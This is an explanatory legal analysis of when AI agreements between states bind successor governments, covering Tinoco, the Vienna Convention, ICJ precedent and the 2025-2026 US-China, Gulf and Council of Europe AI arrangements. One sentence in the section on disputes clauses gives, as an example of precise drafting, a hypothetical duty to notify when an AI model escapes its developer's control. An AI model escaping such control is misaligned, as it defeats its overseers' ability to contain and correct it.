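# Whether AI agreements between states stay binding after a change of government or without parliament's approval

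## Why a state stays bound when its government changes

Some AI agreements between states concern chips, data centres and computing power for training (compute accords). Others concern testing AI models and sharing the results (evaluation accords). They range from formal treaties that go through parliaments to understandings that the public knows only from press statements. Both kinds of accord can last longer than the governments that made them. An election or a coup may bring in people who opposed the agreement, and in some countries the parliament will never have voted on it.

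It is settled in international law that the party to a treaty is the state, which remains the same party when its government changes. A new president or cabinet therefore inherits the old one's treaties, as it does its debts, and has to keep to them until it finds a lawful way out. "Treaty" here means any agreement between states that they intend to be binding under international law, whatever its title, so an exchange of diplomatic notes can be one. A pledge that governments do not mean to be legally binding is a political commitment, which a later government can drop without breaking the law of treaties.

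### The Tinoco arbitration

The classic example is a dispute between Great Britain and Costa Rica, which William Howard Taft, then Chief Justice of the United States, decided as sole arbitrator in October 1923. The case was an unusually hard test of the rule because the government that made the promises had come to power through a coup.

In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the army to overthrow President Alfredo González. Tinoco called an election, won it by about 61,000 votes to 259, and replaced the constitution of 1871 with a new one. In 1919 his regime lost support, he left for Europe, and the government collapsed in September. Costa Rica went back to the old constitution and elected a new government under it. In August 1920 the restored Congress overrode a presidential veto to pass the Law of Nullities. The law annulled every contract the executive had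 made with private persons under Tinoco, whether or not the legislature at the time had approved it. It also annulled the decree authorizing the issue of 15 million colones in banknotes.

This harmed two British-owned companies. The Royal Bank of Canada was left with 998 notes of 1,000 colones each. The Central Costa Rica Petroleum Company held a 1918 concession to look for oil in four of the country's eight provinces and to exploit what it found for fifty years. Britain took up both companies' claims.

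Taft's 1923 award, published by the United Nations as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims*, sets out Costa Rica's four general defences. Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had never headed a real government, and that his acts violated the constitution of 1871 and so created no obligations. It also argued that Britain could not rely on the regime's promises after refusing to recognise it, and that the companies had accepted that Costa Rican courts would settle their disputes.

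Taft rejected all four. He started from a principle in John Bassett Moore's digest of international law: "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired". Whether Tinoco's regime counted as a government was then a question of fact. The courts had sat, Congress had legislated, no rival government had operated on Costa Rican soil, and twenty states had recognised the regime. The United States, Britain, France and Italy had refused to. But the American refusal, and probably the others, rested on how Tinoco had taken power, which made it weak evidence about who was running the country. Britain's own refusal did not bar its claim, because Costa Rica's new government had not changed its position in reliance on it.

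The constitutional defence bears most directly on agreements made without a parliament's approval. Taft answered that a revolution by its nature breaks the old constitution. If a regime had to conform to the constitution it had overthrown, no revolution could produce a government able to bind the state. The restored constitution of 1871 did not help the defence either, because for international purposes it had the same standing as a law passed after the obligations arose.

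If a usurper's promises can bind the elected government that follows, a party that wins an ordinary election cannot reject its predecessor's promises just because the government has changed. Taft quoted the jurist Edwin Borchard, who had noted that some Latin American states declared a usurper's acts void, but that foreign governments generally insisted that they honor those acts anyway.

Britain still got very little. Continuity only put the restored government in the same legal position as Tinoco's, so Taft then considered whether the claims would have been valid against Tinoco.

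The bank's claim failed. Taft concluded from treasury records that its money had funded $200,000 in payments to Tinoco and his brother José Joaquín. Half went to Tinoco for expenses on a trip abroad. The other half paid José Joaquín four years' salary and expenses in advance for a post as minister to Italy. The regime was visibly about to fall, and Taft held that the bank must have known it was financing two refugees and not the Costa Rican state. The bank recovered only a $100,000 mortgage that Costa Rica had since obtained over José Joaquín's estate.

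The oil concession failed because it lacked a required approval. The concession exempted the company from most future taxes, and under Tinoco's own constitution of 1917 only the two chambers of Congress sitting as one body could grant such an exemption. Only the Chamber of Deputies had approved the concession. Tinoco's government could have refused to honor the contract on that ground, so its successor could too.

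That last holding does not carry over to treaties. The concession was a contract with a private company, and Taft tested it against the national law in force at the time. Under international law, a missing approval invalidates an agreement between states much less readily. The case is also limited authority for the rule that treaties survive a change of government. Taft quoted with approval Borchard's proposition that a regime's treaties generally bind its successors, but he did not need to apply it because no treaty of Tinoco's was before him.

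### The international plane and the domestic plane

An agreement raises two legal questions that can have different answers: whether the state owes an obligation to other states, and whether the state's own courts will enforce it. Lawyers say the first arises on the international plane and the second on the domestic plane.

Taft gave the United States as an example. Under its Constitution, a later statute can override a treaty, and the Supreme Court then has to apply the statute. An international tribunal would instead give effect to the treaty. Suppose the United States agreed by treaty to let foreign inspectors test its most capable AI models, and a later Congress passed a law forbidding the inspections. American courts would enforce the ban, but the United States would still owe the inspections to its treaty partners and would breach the treaty each time it refused one.

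The gap between a state's international obligations and its domestic law can also exist from the first day. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a report for the US Congress, describes "non-self-executing" treaty provisions, which bind the United States internationally but cannot be enforced by American courts until Congress passes a law giving them domestic effect. Conversely, a parliament can write a purely political commitment into a statute. Its courts will then enforce the statute, but other states gain no treaty right to insist that it stay in force.

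When a minister explains that the courts struck an agreement down, or that parliament never passed the necessary law, that may be a complete answer at home, but it doesn't settle whether the state is still bound under international law.

### Articles 26 and 27 of the Vienna Convention

The modern rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make, interpret and end treaties. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. This principle is called *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". Under Article 27, a party may not use its own internal law to justify a failure to perform a treaty. The one exception, in Article 46, is for certain serious violations of national rules on who may conclude treaties.

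Some states at the drafting conference wanted Article 26 to cover only "valid" treaties, or only treaties "regularly concluded". In a report on the Convention, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), the US Secretary of State called the defeat of that attempt the conference's most significant action on this part of the text. The worry was that a state might use such words to stop performing a treaty before it had established that the treaty was invalid. A new government might be tempted to do this if it thinks its predecessor signed a treaty improperly.

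Article 27 bars a state from using the rank its own law gives to treaties as a defence against its treaty partners. It does not make treaties superior to national statutes inside any country. When the American delegation voted for the article, it stressed that each state remains free to decide how treaties rank against its constitution and its other laws. The U.S. Senate document reproduces this explanation.

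Costa Rica has tried to preserve part of the defence. The list of parties and reservations in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* records its view that Article 27 refers to "secondary law" and does not reach provisions of its constitution. This view is close to the constitutional argument that Costa Rica lost before Taft, and it is hard to reconcile with the article, which refers to internal law without exempting constitutions. Guatemala, by contrast, withdrew its reservation to Article 27 in April 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*.

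### Why the Convention matters for the United States

The United States signed the Convention on 24 April 1970, and President Nixon sent it to the Senate in November 1971. The Senate has never consented to it, so the United States is still only a signatory. The United Nations lists 118 parties, and the Seychelles became the 119th in May 2026.

Much of the Convention applies to the United States as customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention. Customary rules grow out of the general practice of states acting from a sense of legal obligation, and much of the Convention wrote down rules that already existed in this form. The State Department considers many of the provisions customary, in a statement reproduced for judges in the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014). American federal courts have called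 the Convention an "authoritative guide" to the customary law of treaties.

Mulligan cites the former official Stephen Rademaker, who told a Senate hearing in 2016 that, in the Senate's opinion, the Convention departs from custom in important respects. This objection looks weak for Article 27, though it may have force for some other articles. The Secretary of State's 1971 report described Article 27 as restating a long-standing customary principle, and added that the United States had for many years refused to accept domestic law as an excuse from its treaty partners. Taft had reasoned similarly half a century earlier.

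China joined the Convention in 1997 but the United States has not, so customary international law would govern a binding AI treaty between them. Lawyers on both sides would probably still argue from the Convention's text.

### Signature, approval, ratification, entry into force

A treaty usually becomes binding in stages, and the agreement that sent the Tinoco dispute to arbitration is a typical example. British and Costa Rican representatives signed it in San José on 12 January 1922. Costa Rica's Congress had to approve it, and did so in May with an added understanding about the defences Costa Rica could raise. Britain accepted the addition in September. The two governments exchanged ratifications in Washington on 7 March 1923, and the treaty required them to approach an arbitrator only after that exchange.

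Signing a treaty usually ends the negotiation. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign without producing written authority, but most other officials need a document called "full powers". Some treaties bind on signature alone, if the states intended that. Where a signature is subject to ratification, the state does not yet have to perform the treaty, but it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is subject to ratification.

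Legislative approval is the vote or other consent of a parliament that national law may require before the executive can bind the state. It is a purely domestic act. Ratification, as the United Nations text defines it, is an international act by which the state establishes its consent to be bound. The governments typically exchange ratification documents if a treaty has two parties, but if it has many, each deposits its document with a depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty's records.

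American usage blurs the difference between consenting to a treaty's ratification and ratifying it. When the Senate passes a "resolution of ratification" (Congressional Research Service 2026), people report that it has ratified the treaty, but it has only consented. The president can still decline to ratify, for instance because the Senate's conditions are unacceptable (Congressional Research Service, *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties*). The word "treaty" is also confusing, because in American law it generally means only an agreement that has received the Senate's consent, which is better called a Senate-approved treaty. The president also concludes executive agreements, which bind the United States internationally without going to the Senate as treaties. Mulligan notes that the country makes most of its international commitments outside the Senate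 process. The lack of a Senate vote is therefore poor evidence that the United States is not bound.

A treaty starts to operate when it enters into force. The treaty normally sets the date or conditions for this, and if it does not, it enters into force only once all the negotiating states have consented. A state can ratify a treaty years before then. Nigeria ratified the Vienna Convention in July 1969, but the Convention did not enter into force until January 1980.

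### The order of questions

A legal adviser to a new government that has inherited an AI agreement would do well to check first whether the text shows that the governments meant to create legal obligations. That may settle the matter for the understandings on AI that the United States and China announced in 2026. If the text is meant to bind, the next question is whether this state consented to be bound, whether by signature, ratification or some other agreed act. The adviser can then check whether the constitution or a statute required parliament's approval and, if that approval is missing, whether international law allows the state to rely on the omission, given Article 27.

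The question of whether a later government may leave an agreement comes last, although politicians tend to ask it first, because a state can withdraw only from an agreement it consented to. The lack of a parliamentary vote is not a defect if national law did not require one.

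## Telling a binding AI agreement from a political commitment

Governments seldom state whether they intend an agreement to be legally binding, so a legal adviser usually has to infer this from evidence. The Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty does not mention intent, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, requires it. *The ICJ rules on land and maritime dispute*, by the law firm Fietta, quotes the court's 2025 holding that "intention of the parties to be legally bound is necessary" for a document to be a treaty.

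### The basic test: terms and circumstances

The usual starting point is a joint communiqué that the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey gave journalists in Brussels in May 1975, after meeting to discuss their rival claims to the Aegean seabed. The communiqué, which nobody had signed or initialled, recorded their decision that the International Court of Justice should resolve the continental shelf dispute. Greece sued in 1976, arguing that the communiqué was an agreement that let either country bring the case alone.

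In its 1978 judgment in *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf*, the ICJ said it knew of no rule that would stop a joint communiqué from being an international agreement. It looked at the communiqué's terms and the circumstances in which Greece and Turkey had drawn it up, rather than its form. Greece lost on both, because the wording did not clearly allow one country to sue without the other, and in the preceding months the two governments had been discussing a joint submission to the court, with Turkey wanting negotiations first. The court found by twelve votes to two that it had no jurisdiction, and left the two governments to work out what other effect, if any, the communiqué had.

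So an unsigned press statement on AI could in principle be a treaty. But a court is unlikely to find a promise in it if neither government had reason to expect that promise from the other's negotiating position.

### Verbs and labels

Drafters usually write that the "parties shall" do something if they want it to be binding, and that the "participants" "should", "intend to" or "will" do it if they do not. British officials follow this convention closely. They title non-binding texts "memorandum of understanding" and write that these "come into effect", whereas a treaty "enters into force". American government lawyers put less weight on the title, and some American memorandums of understanding are binding.

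These conventions are useful evidence, but they can mislead. In a 2002 declaration on the South China Sea, China and the states of Southeast Asia "undertake" to resolve their disputes peacefully. China later argued that this verb created an obligation to negotiate, which would have barred the Philippines from going to arbitration. In 2015 the arbitral tribunal found that the governments had not meant the declaration to be legally binding, partly because of how they, including China, had described it when they adopted it and afterwards.

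The ICJ reached the opposite conclusion in *Qatar v. Bahrain*. Saudi Arabia was mediating a dispute between the two countries over some islands and their maritime boundary. On 25 December 1990, the three foreign ministers signed minutes of a meeting in Doha. The minutes reaffirmed earlier commitments and gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a solution. After that, the parties could take the matter to the ICJ under a formula Bahrain had proposed. Qatar filed its case in July 1991.

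In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the ICJ held that the minutes were an international agreement because they listed commitments that the two governments had accepted. The court rejected Bahrain's objection that the minutes were only a record of negotiations.

Bahrain's foreign minister had also stated that he never thought he was committing his country to a legally binding agreement. He explained that under Bahrain's constitution, a treaty concerning the state's territory could take effect only after the state had enacted it as law. He said he therefore could not have signed a treaty that took effect at once, and had been prepared only to record a political understanding.

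The court saw no need to decide what the minister had intended. He had signed a text recording his government's commitments, some of which applied immediately, and he could not say afterwards that it was merely political. The same reasoning would probably defeat a new government's claim that its predecessor never meant a signed AI accord to be binding, if the accord lists definite commitments. The constitution mattered here only as evidence of the minister's intent. Article 46 governs the separate question of whether breaking a constitutional rule can undo the state's consent.

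### Clauses on legal force, entry into force and disputes

The best evidence is a clause in which the governments state whether the agreement is binding. If they state that it creates no rights or obligations under international law, that is normally enough to conclude that it is a political commitment.

Without such a clause, the final provisions often help show whether the agreement is binding. A clause on entry into force suggests a treaty, because a political commitment has no legal force to bring into effect. In 2017 the ICJ held that a 2009 memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia was a treaty, partly because it had a clause bringing it into force on signature. A clause that sends disputes to a court or an arbitrator also suggests a treaty. The absence of a disputes clause is much weaker evidence, since many treaties leave disputes to negotiation.

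Precise wording also suggests that an agreement is binding. A promise to notify the other government within 24 hours when an AI model escapes its developer's control gives a tribunal much more to apply than a promise to "cooperate on AI safety," which gives it almost nothing. But precision isn't conclusive, because governments sometimes write precise political commitments, and treaties can be vague.

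### Registration and later conduct

Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat. A state that has not registered a treaty cannot rely on it before the ICJ or any other UN body. But registration is weak evidence of intent, because one side can register a text alone and the Secretariat does not rule on whether the text is a treaty. Qatar registered the Doha minutes only in June 1991, shortly before it sued. The court held that late registration or non-registration does not affect whether an agreement is valid. Reporting a text to a national parliament is also weak evidence of intent, because American law now requires the government to report some non-binding texts to Congress.

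The governments' later conduct can matter more. In 2003, during talks with Equatorial Guinea, Gabon produced a document titled a convention and dated 12 September 1974. The presidents of both countries had supposedly signed it in the city of Bata, settling their land and sea boundaries and the ownership of three small islands. Gabon could supply only photocopies. It registered the document with the UN in 2004, and Equatorial Guinea objected.

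In May 2025 the ICJ found by fourteen votes to one that the Bata Convention "is not a treaty having the force of law" between the two states in the dispute (ICJ 2025). *A Commentary on the Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands*, published on EJIL: Talk!, recounts that the court noted the document "could be characterized as a treaty". The states' conduct counted against it. For almost three decades they had acted as if their boundaries were still unsettled, and neither had relied on the convention against the other.

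The court disregarded what Bahrain's minister had privately intended, but it relied on conduct to find that a document resembling a treaty was not binding. These results are consistent if "intent" means what both governments showed each other. Qatar could not have known the minister's thoughts when he signed, whereas both sides' silence about the Bata Convention was public. This makes it worth recording what officials say about an AI agreement in the months after a summit.

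Some scholars doubt that intent matters much. Jan Klabbers argued in *The Concept of Treaty in International Law* (1996) that when governments record commitments to each other, they make a legal agreement, whatever they later say about it. The Doha minutes are good evidence for this view. The Bata judgment weakens it, because the court asked whether the two states had meant to be bound even though the text was full of commitments.

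The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that drafts statements of international law, has been working on this problem since 2023, when it took up the topic of "non-legally binding international agreements" with the French jurist Mathias Forteau as special rapporteur. Forteau reported in 2024 and 2025, and his second report proposed a first set of draft conclusions. Some governments and members of the Commission objected to the topic's name because they felt that "agreements" already sounds binding. The Commission has not finished, and its conclusions would be guidance for states and courts, not a treaty. For now, the ICJ's judgments are the best guide.

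### When spoken words bind

The Vienna Convention applies only to written agreements, but its Article 3 leaves the legal force of unwritten ones intact. The classic case is a reply that Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, gave a Danish diplomat in July 1919. The diplomat had told him that Denmark would not oppose Norway's claim to Spitsbergen, and that he hoped Norway would not object to Danish sovereignty over all of Greenland. Eight days later Ihlen replied that the Norwegian government would make no difficulties about Greenland, and he made a written note of his words.

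In 1931 a different Norwegian cabinet proclaimed the occupation of part of eastern Greenland. Denmark sued in the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, and won in 1933. The court considered it beyond dispute that Ihlen's reply bound Norway, because he was the foreign minister and had spoken for his government in answer to another state's official request on a matter within his responsibilities. His spoken reply in 1919 therefore limited what a later government could do.

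A state can also bind itself without any agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. During 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that the tests planned for that summer would be the last above ground. They did so in communiqués, press conferences, a television interview and a speech at the UN. In December the ICJ, split nine to six, held that these statements legally obliged France to stop. A public declaration can create an obligation if the state intends to be bound by it, even if no other state accepts it or gives anything in return.

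The court also said that statements limiting a state's freedom should be read narrowly. It did this in 1986, in a boundary dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told a journalist that his country would comply even if an African mediation commission found that the frontier ran through Bamako, Mali's capital. The court did not treat the remark as a legal commitment, because the two countries could easily have made an ordinary agreement to accept the commission's findings and had not. France's position had been different, since it addressed its statements to the world at large and had no single partner to sign an agreement with.

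Whether a statement binds a state also depends on who makes it. Officials who can sign a treaty without full powers can bind their states by what they say. The ICJ accepted in 2006 that other ministers can sometimes do so, but only on matters within their own field.

### The AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

President Trump hosted President Xi in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments then reported the results in separate statements, according to Mint's *US, China set up AI dialogue*. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese list in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on AI are short and nearly parallel.

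| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The two countries agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
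| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such item |

These passages can reasonably be read as recording a treaty. After *Aegean Sea*, their appearance in press statements does not rule that out. Both presidents have the power to bind their states. The verb in both texts is "agree", the dialogue has a purpose and a date, and the two accounts match closely enough to suggest that officials had settled the substance together. The American government also kept treating the matter as agreed. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

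The case against treating it as binding is stronger. In Brussels and in Doha, both sides had at least adopted a single text. Here each government published its own, and the two differ. A meeting in October would have satisfied the White House text but not the Chinese one. Under the American wording the dialogue already existed, while under the Chinese wording the two sides had agreed to create it. These differences are small, but lawyers preparing a treaty would have removed them.

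The two governments used different names for the technology, but they probably meant the same systems, because the White House presents "super intelligence" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence". If the term instead had its common meaning of AI far more capable than any human, the American channel would cover much less than the Chinese one and would exclude an incident with an ordinary chatbot. The different names are better evidence that the governments had no agreed text than that they meant different systems. According to the American account, the leaders had agreed on the new term. China's foreign ministry did not confirm this, and replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

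The surrounding items also point to a political commitment. The Chinese list calls its contents "deliverables and understandings" and includes the loan of two giant pandas. The two presidents endorsed the trade outcomes and gave instructions to implement them, but the Chinese text mentions no such instruction for the AI item. After the eight points, the text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication. The governments could have announced a separate document for AI in the same way, but they did not.

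Neither text defines an incident or contains a clause on legal force, entry into force or disputes. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to trigger the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A tribunal would therefore struggle to identify a breach.

The September understanding is therefore best read as a political commitment. A later American or Chinese government could stop attending the dialogue, or leave the channel unused, without violating a treaty. Even if a court ruled that the understanding was binding, there would be little to enforce beyond one exchange of views and the creation of a channel with no agreed rules for its use.

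### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

A lawyer arguing that the agreement is binding would start with the Ihlen declaration of 1919. That was also unsigned, and a head of state has at least as much authority as a foreign minister. The agreement was reciprocal, like the exchange over Greenland and Spitsbergen, because each side would limit its armed forces in return for the other doing the same. The subject is serious and the promise is fairly concrete. Bessent, who had been in Shenzhen with the president, listed the agreement among the trip's major achievements.

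It is hard to establish what Trump and Xi said. Ihlen wrote down his own reply, so the court had agreed wording to interpret. For Shenzhen, the public has only Bessent's summary, which is inconsistent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then, in the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both versions use "should", but they differ in scope. The first would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while the second would leave that choice to the machine, provided that a person had ordered the operation. A court could not choose between them without knowing what the presidents had said.

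China's account does not supply the missing information. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is a general aim that does not mention military decisions. Trump's own remarks on 20 November were about future plans. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we're going to do some joint guardrails", with no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

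The presidents could easily have written the pledge down. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that China, Russia and the United States released a written declaration on nuclear risks the day they met. Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that both governments' accounts included that point. That pledge was also political, but both sides had stated it. The lack of any text from Shenzhen looks deliberate and counts against an intent to be bound, much as the lack of an ordinary agreement did in the Mali case.

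The argument that the understanding is a pair of binding one-sided promises, like the French statements on nuclear tests, is weaker still. France's president and ministers publicly announced a specific decision several times. Neither Trump nor Xi is on record promising publicly to keep humans in military decisions. Bessent spoke in public, but he runs the Treasury, and military operations are outside his field. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

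On the public evidence, the Shenzhen understanding does not bind either state. The presidents' interpreters and aides presumably took notes, and the argument from Ihlen would be much stronger if those notes recorded a definite exchange of promises. A state relying on the notes would still have to show that both presidents meant to accept a legal obligation.

### The compute and evaluation accords of 2025 and 2026

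Officials' signatures and several pages of text do not make agreements on chips, data centres and model testing treaties, though they usually make them look more formal than the summit understandings.

The UK-US Technology Prosperity Deal is the clearest example of a political commitment. Trump and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed it in September 2025 as a memorandum of understanding on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Among other things, it provides for the two countries' AI testing institutes to work together on measuring what advanced models can do. The deal is written in the language of intentions and cooperation, and British officials reserve the title "memorandum of understanding" for non-binding texts. Its terms make it operative alongside progress on the wider Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025, whose general terms provide that it "does not constitute a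 legally binding agreement". It would be strange if the two governments had made a binding AI treaty conditional on a trade deal that they had expressly kept non-binding.

In December 2025 newspapers reported that the United States had suspended the technology deal because it was unhappy with progress on trade issues, including Britain's digital services tax and food standards. Britain replied that it remained committed to the deal. If the deal had been a treaty, the United States would have needed a legal ground to suspend it, either in the text or in the general law of treaties. Because it was a political commitment, the United States could suspend it without one. Neither country had held an election since the signing, so a change of government is not the only threat to such accords.

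The arrangement with the United Arab Emirates is harder to classify. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced an AI partnership and plans for a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States to keep American technology from reaching others. These promises are more definite than anything in the British deal, but the announcements do not show whether the governments accepted legal obligations or how either could enforce them. Without the underlying text, "political commitment" is the safer classification, though not a certain one.

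The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership between the United States and Saudi Arabia dates from the crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025. The White House called it a memorandum of understanding that would give the kingdom access to American AI systems while protecting American technology. An American memorandum can be binding, so the name is little evidence of the partnership's legal status. During the same visit, the two governments also announced that they had completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation, which the White House presented as the legal foundation for a partnership lasting decades. It made no similar statement about AI, so the AI memorandum is probably a political commitment.

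Both Gulf arrangements depend in practice on American export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to both G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, with that limit applying to each company. A licence gives a company permission under American law but does not by itself give either state a treaty right to future chips. If a later administration tightened the rules, it would not be breaking a promise that international law protects.

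The US-China dialogue may also produce an evaluation accord. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in the New York speech that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. That expectation is well short of an agreement, but if the two countries signed a text on testing, it would have to be assessed separately by the same criteria to determine whether it was binding.

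### The White House accord with AI companies

The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" of September 2026 cannot be a treaty, however strong its wording, because no other state took part. Its name makes it easy to confuse with an agreement between states, but Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. In a similar case in 1952, the ICJ held that an oil concession between Iran and a British company was only a contract, although the British government had been involved in the negotiations.

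The accord's wording is weak in any case. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* says a government lawyer at the US committee that screens foreign investment would strike out the statement that the signatories "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Its author, who worked on agreements with companies for that committee, would prefer "shall" or "will". The accord uses "will" mainly to promise regular meetings and work on standards. In a British memorandum between governments, "will" is the usual verb for a commitment that is not legally binding, so a word list made for company agreements can mislead when applied to agreements between governments.

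Trump called the accord "morally binding". A later president could abandon it without breaching any obligation to another state, and it gives other governments no right to demand that the companies keep their promises.

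## When a signature binds and when ratification is still needed

A text that is clearly meant to be a treaty binds a state only if that state has consented to it. A signing ceremony is poor evidence of consent, because it looks much the same whether the signatures bind the states or only close the negotiation. A later government inherits the treaty if its predecessor's signature was enough to bind the state, but if ratification was still outstanding, it can decide for itself whether the state joins.

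### Who can sign for a state

Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, in the United Nations text, lets presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers sign without written authority, known as full powers. Ambassadors can adopt (settle the final wording of) a treaty with the country where they serve, but their post alone does not let them consent to it. The same is true of delegates to an international conference. Other officials need full powers, unless the states' practice or other circumstances show that the governments meant to do without them.

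The requirement for full powers could matter for AI agreements, because the officials who handle AI are often not heads of state, heads of government or foreign ministers, who can sign without them. If Bessent, as Treasury Secretary, signed a treaty with China on model testing, he would need full powers, or China would have to show that both governments had treated him as authorised. The same would apply to the director of a national AI testing institute who signed an evaluation accord.

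Under Article 8, a signature by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards. The article does not require the confirmation to take a particular form, so a government that starts sending its test results to the other side, as the accord requires, may well have confirmed a signature it could have disowned.

### How the text decides whether signature is enough

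States can consent to a treaty by any means they agree on. Article 11 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lists signature, an exchange of instruments, ratification, acceptance, approval and accession, and the Convention does not make any of them the default. An adviser therefore has to find out which means the negotiators chose.

Under Article 12, a signature binds the state if the treaty says so, if the negotiating states otherwise agreed that it would, or if the state showed that intention during the talks or in its representative's full powers. Article 14 has nearly the same list for when ratification is needed, but adds that a representative can sign "subject to ratification" even where the treaty does not mention it. An adviser should therefore read the signature page as well as the final clauses.

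Initialing a text usually only fixes its wording, but it counts as a signature if the states agreed that it would. A signature *ad referendum* is provisional and becomes a full signature only when the state confirms it.

Acceptance and approval work like ratification. Accession is the usual route for a state that never signed. Two governments can also make a treaty by exchanging letters, and under Article 13 the exchange itself binds them if the letters provide for that or the governments otherwise agreed to it. A compute agreement could easily take this form.

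Where a treaty needs ratification, Article 16 normally treats a state as having consented when it exchanges or deposits its instrument of ratification, or gives notice of it if the parties agreed to that. Suppose a parliament approves an AI treaty in May and the government loses an election in June, before depositing the instrument. The new government can decline to deposit it, because the parliamentary vote alone did not commit the state to other states. If the old government had deposited it, even on its last day in office, the new one would have been bound unless it found a legal way out of the treaty.

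Under Article 17, a state can consent to part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree. Where a treaty offers a choice between provisions, the state must make clear which it has chosen.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The main AI treaty now awaiting ratification is the Council of Europe's convention on the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Article 30 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) allows the organisation's member states, the EU and the non-member states that helped draft the convention to sign it. It also makes the convention "subject to ratification, acceptance or approval", so signing alone does not bind a state to the substantive rules.

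Ten signatories signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and the total has since reached 21. Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists them all:

| Kind of signatory | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe member states (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
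| Other states (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| International organisation (1) | European Union | 15 May 2026 |

The EU ratified at a meeting of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, after the European Parliament had voted in favour (Council of Europe, 2026). The latest change in the register's log is Albania's signature on 15 June 2026.

The convention needs consent from five signatories, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three, so four more ratifications are needed, and at most one of them can come from a non-member such as Japan or the United States.

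The EU's ratification also counts only once, although the EU has 27 members. All 27 belong to the Council of Europe, but none has signed the convention separately. Unless some do, the three ratifications required from Council of Europe members will have to come from the 15 in the table. Small countries could bring the convention into force, because a ratification by Andorra, Iceland or San Marino counts as much as one by the United Kingdom.

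The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If the fifth ratification came on 10 March, the three months would end on 10 June and the convention would enter into force on 1 July. For a signatory that ratified after the first five, the three months would run from the date it deposited its own ratification. Even if all four missing ratifications arrived before the end of December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

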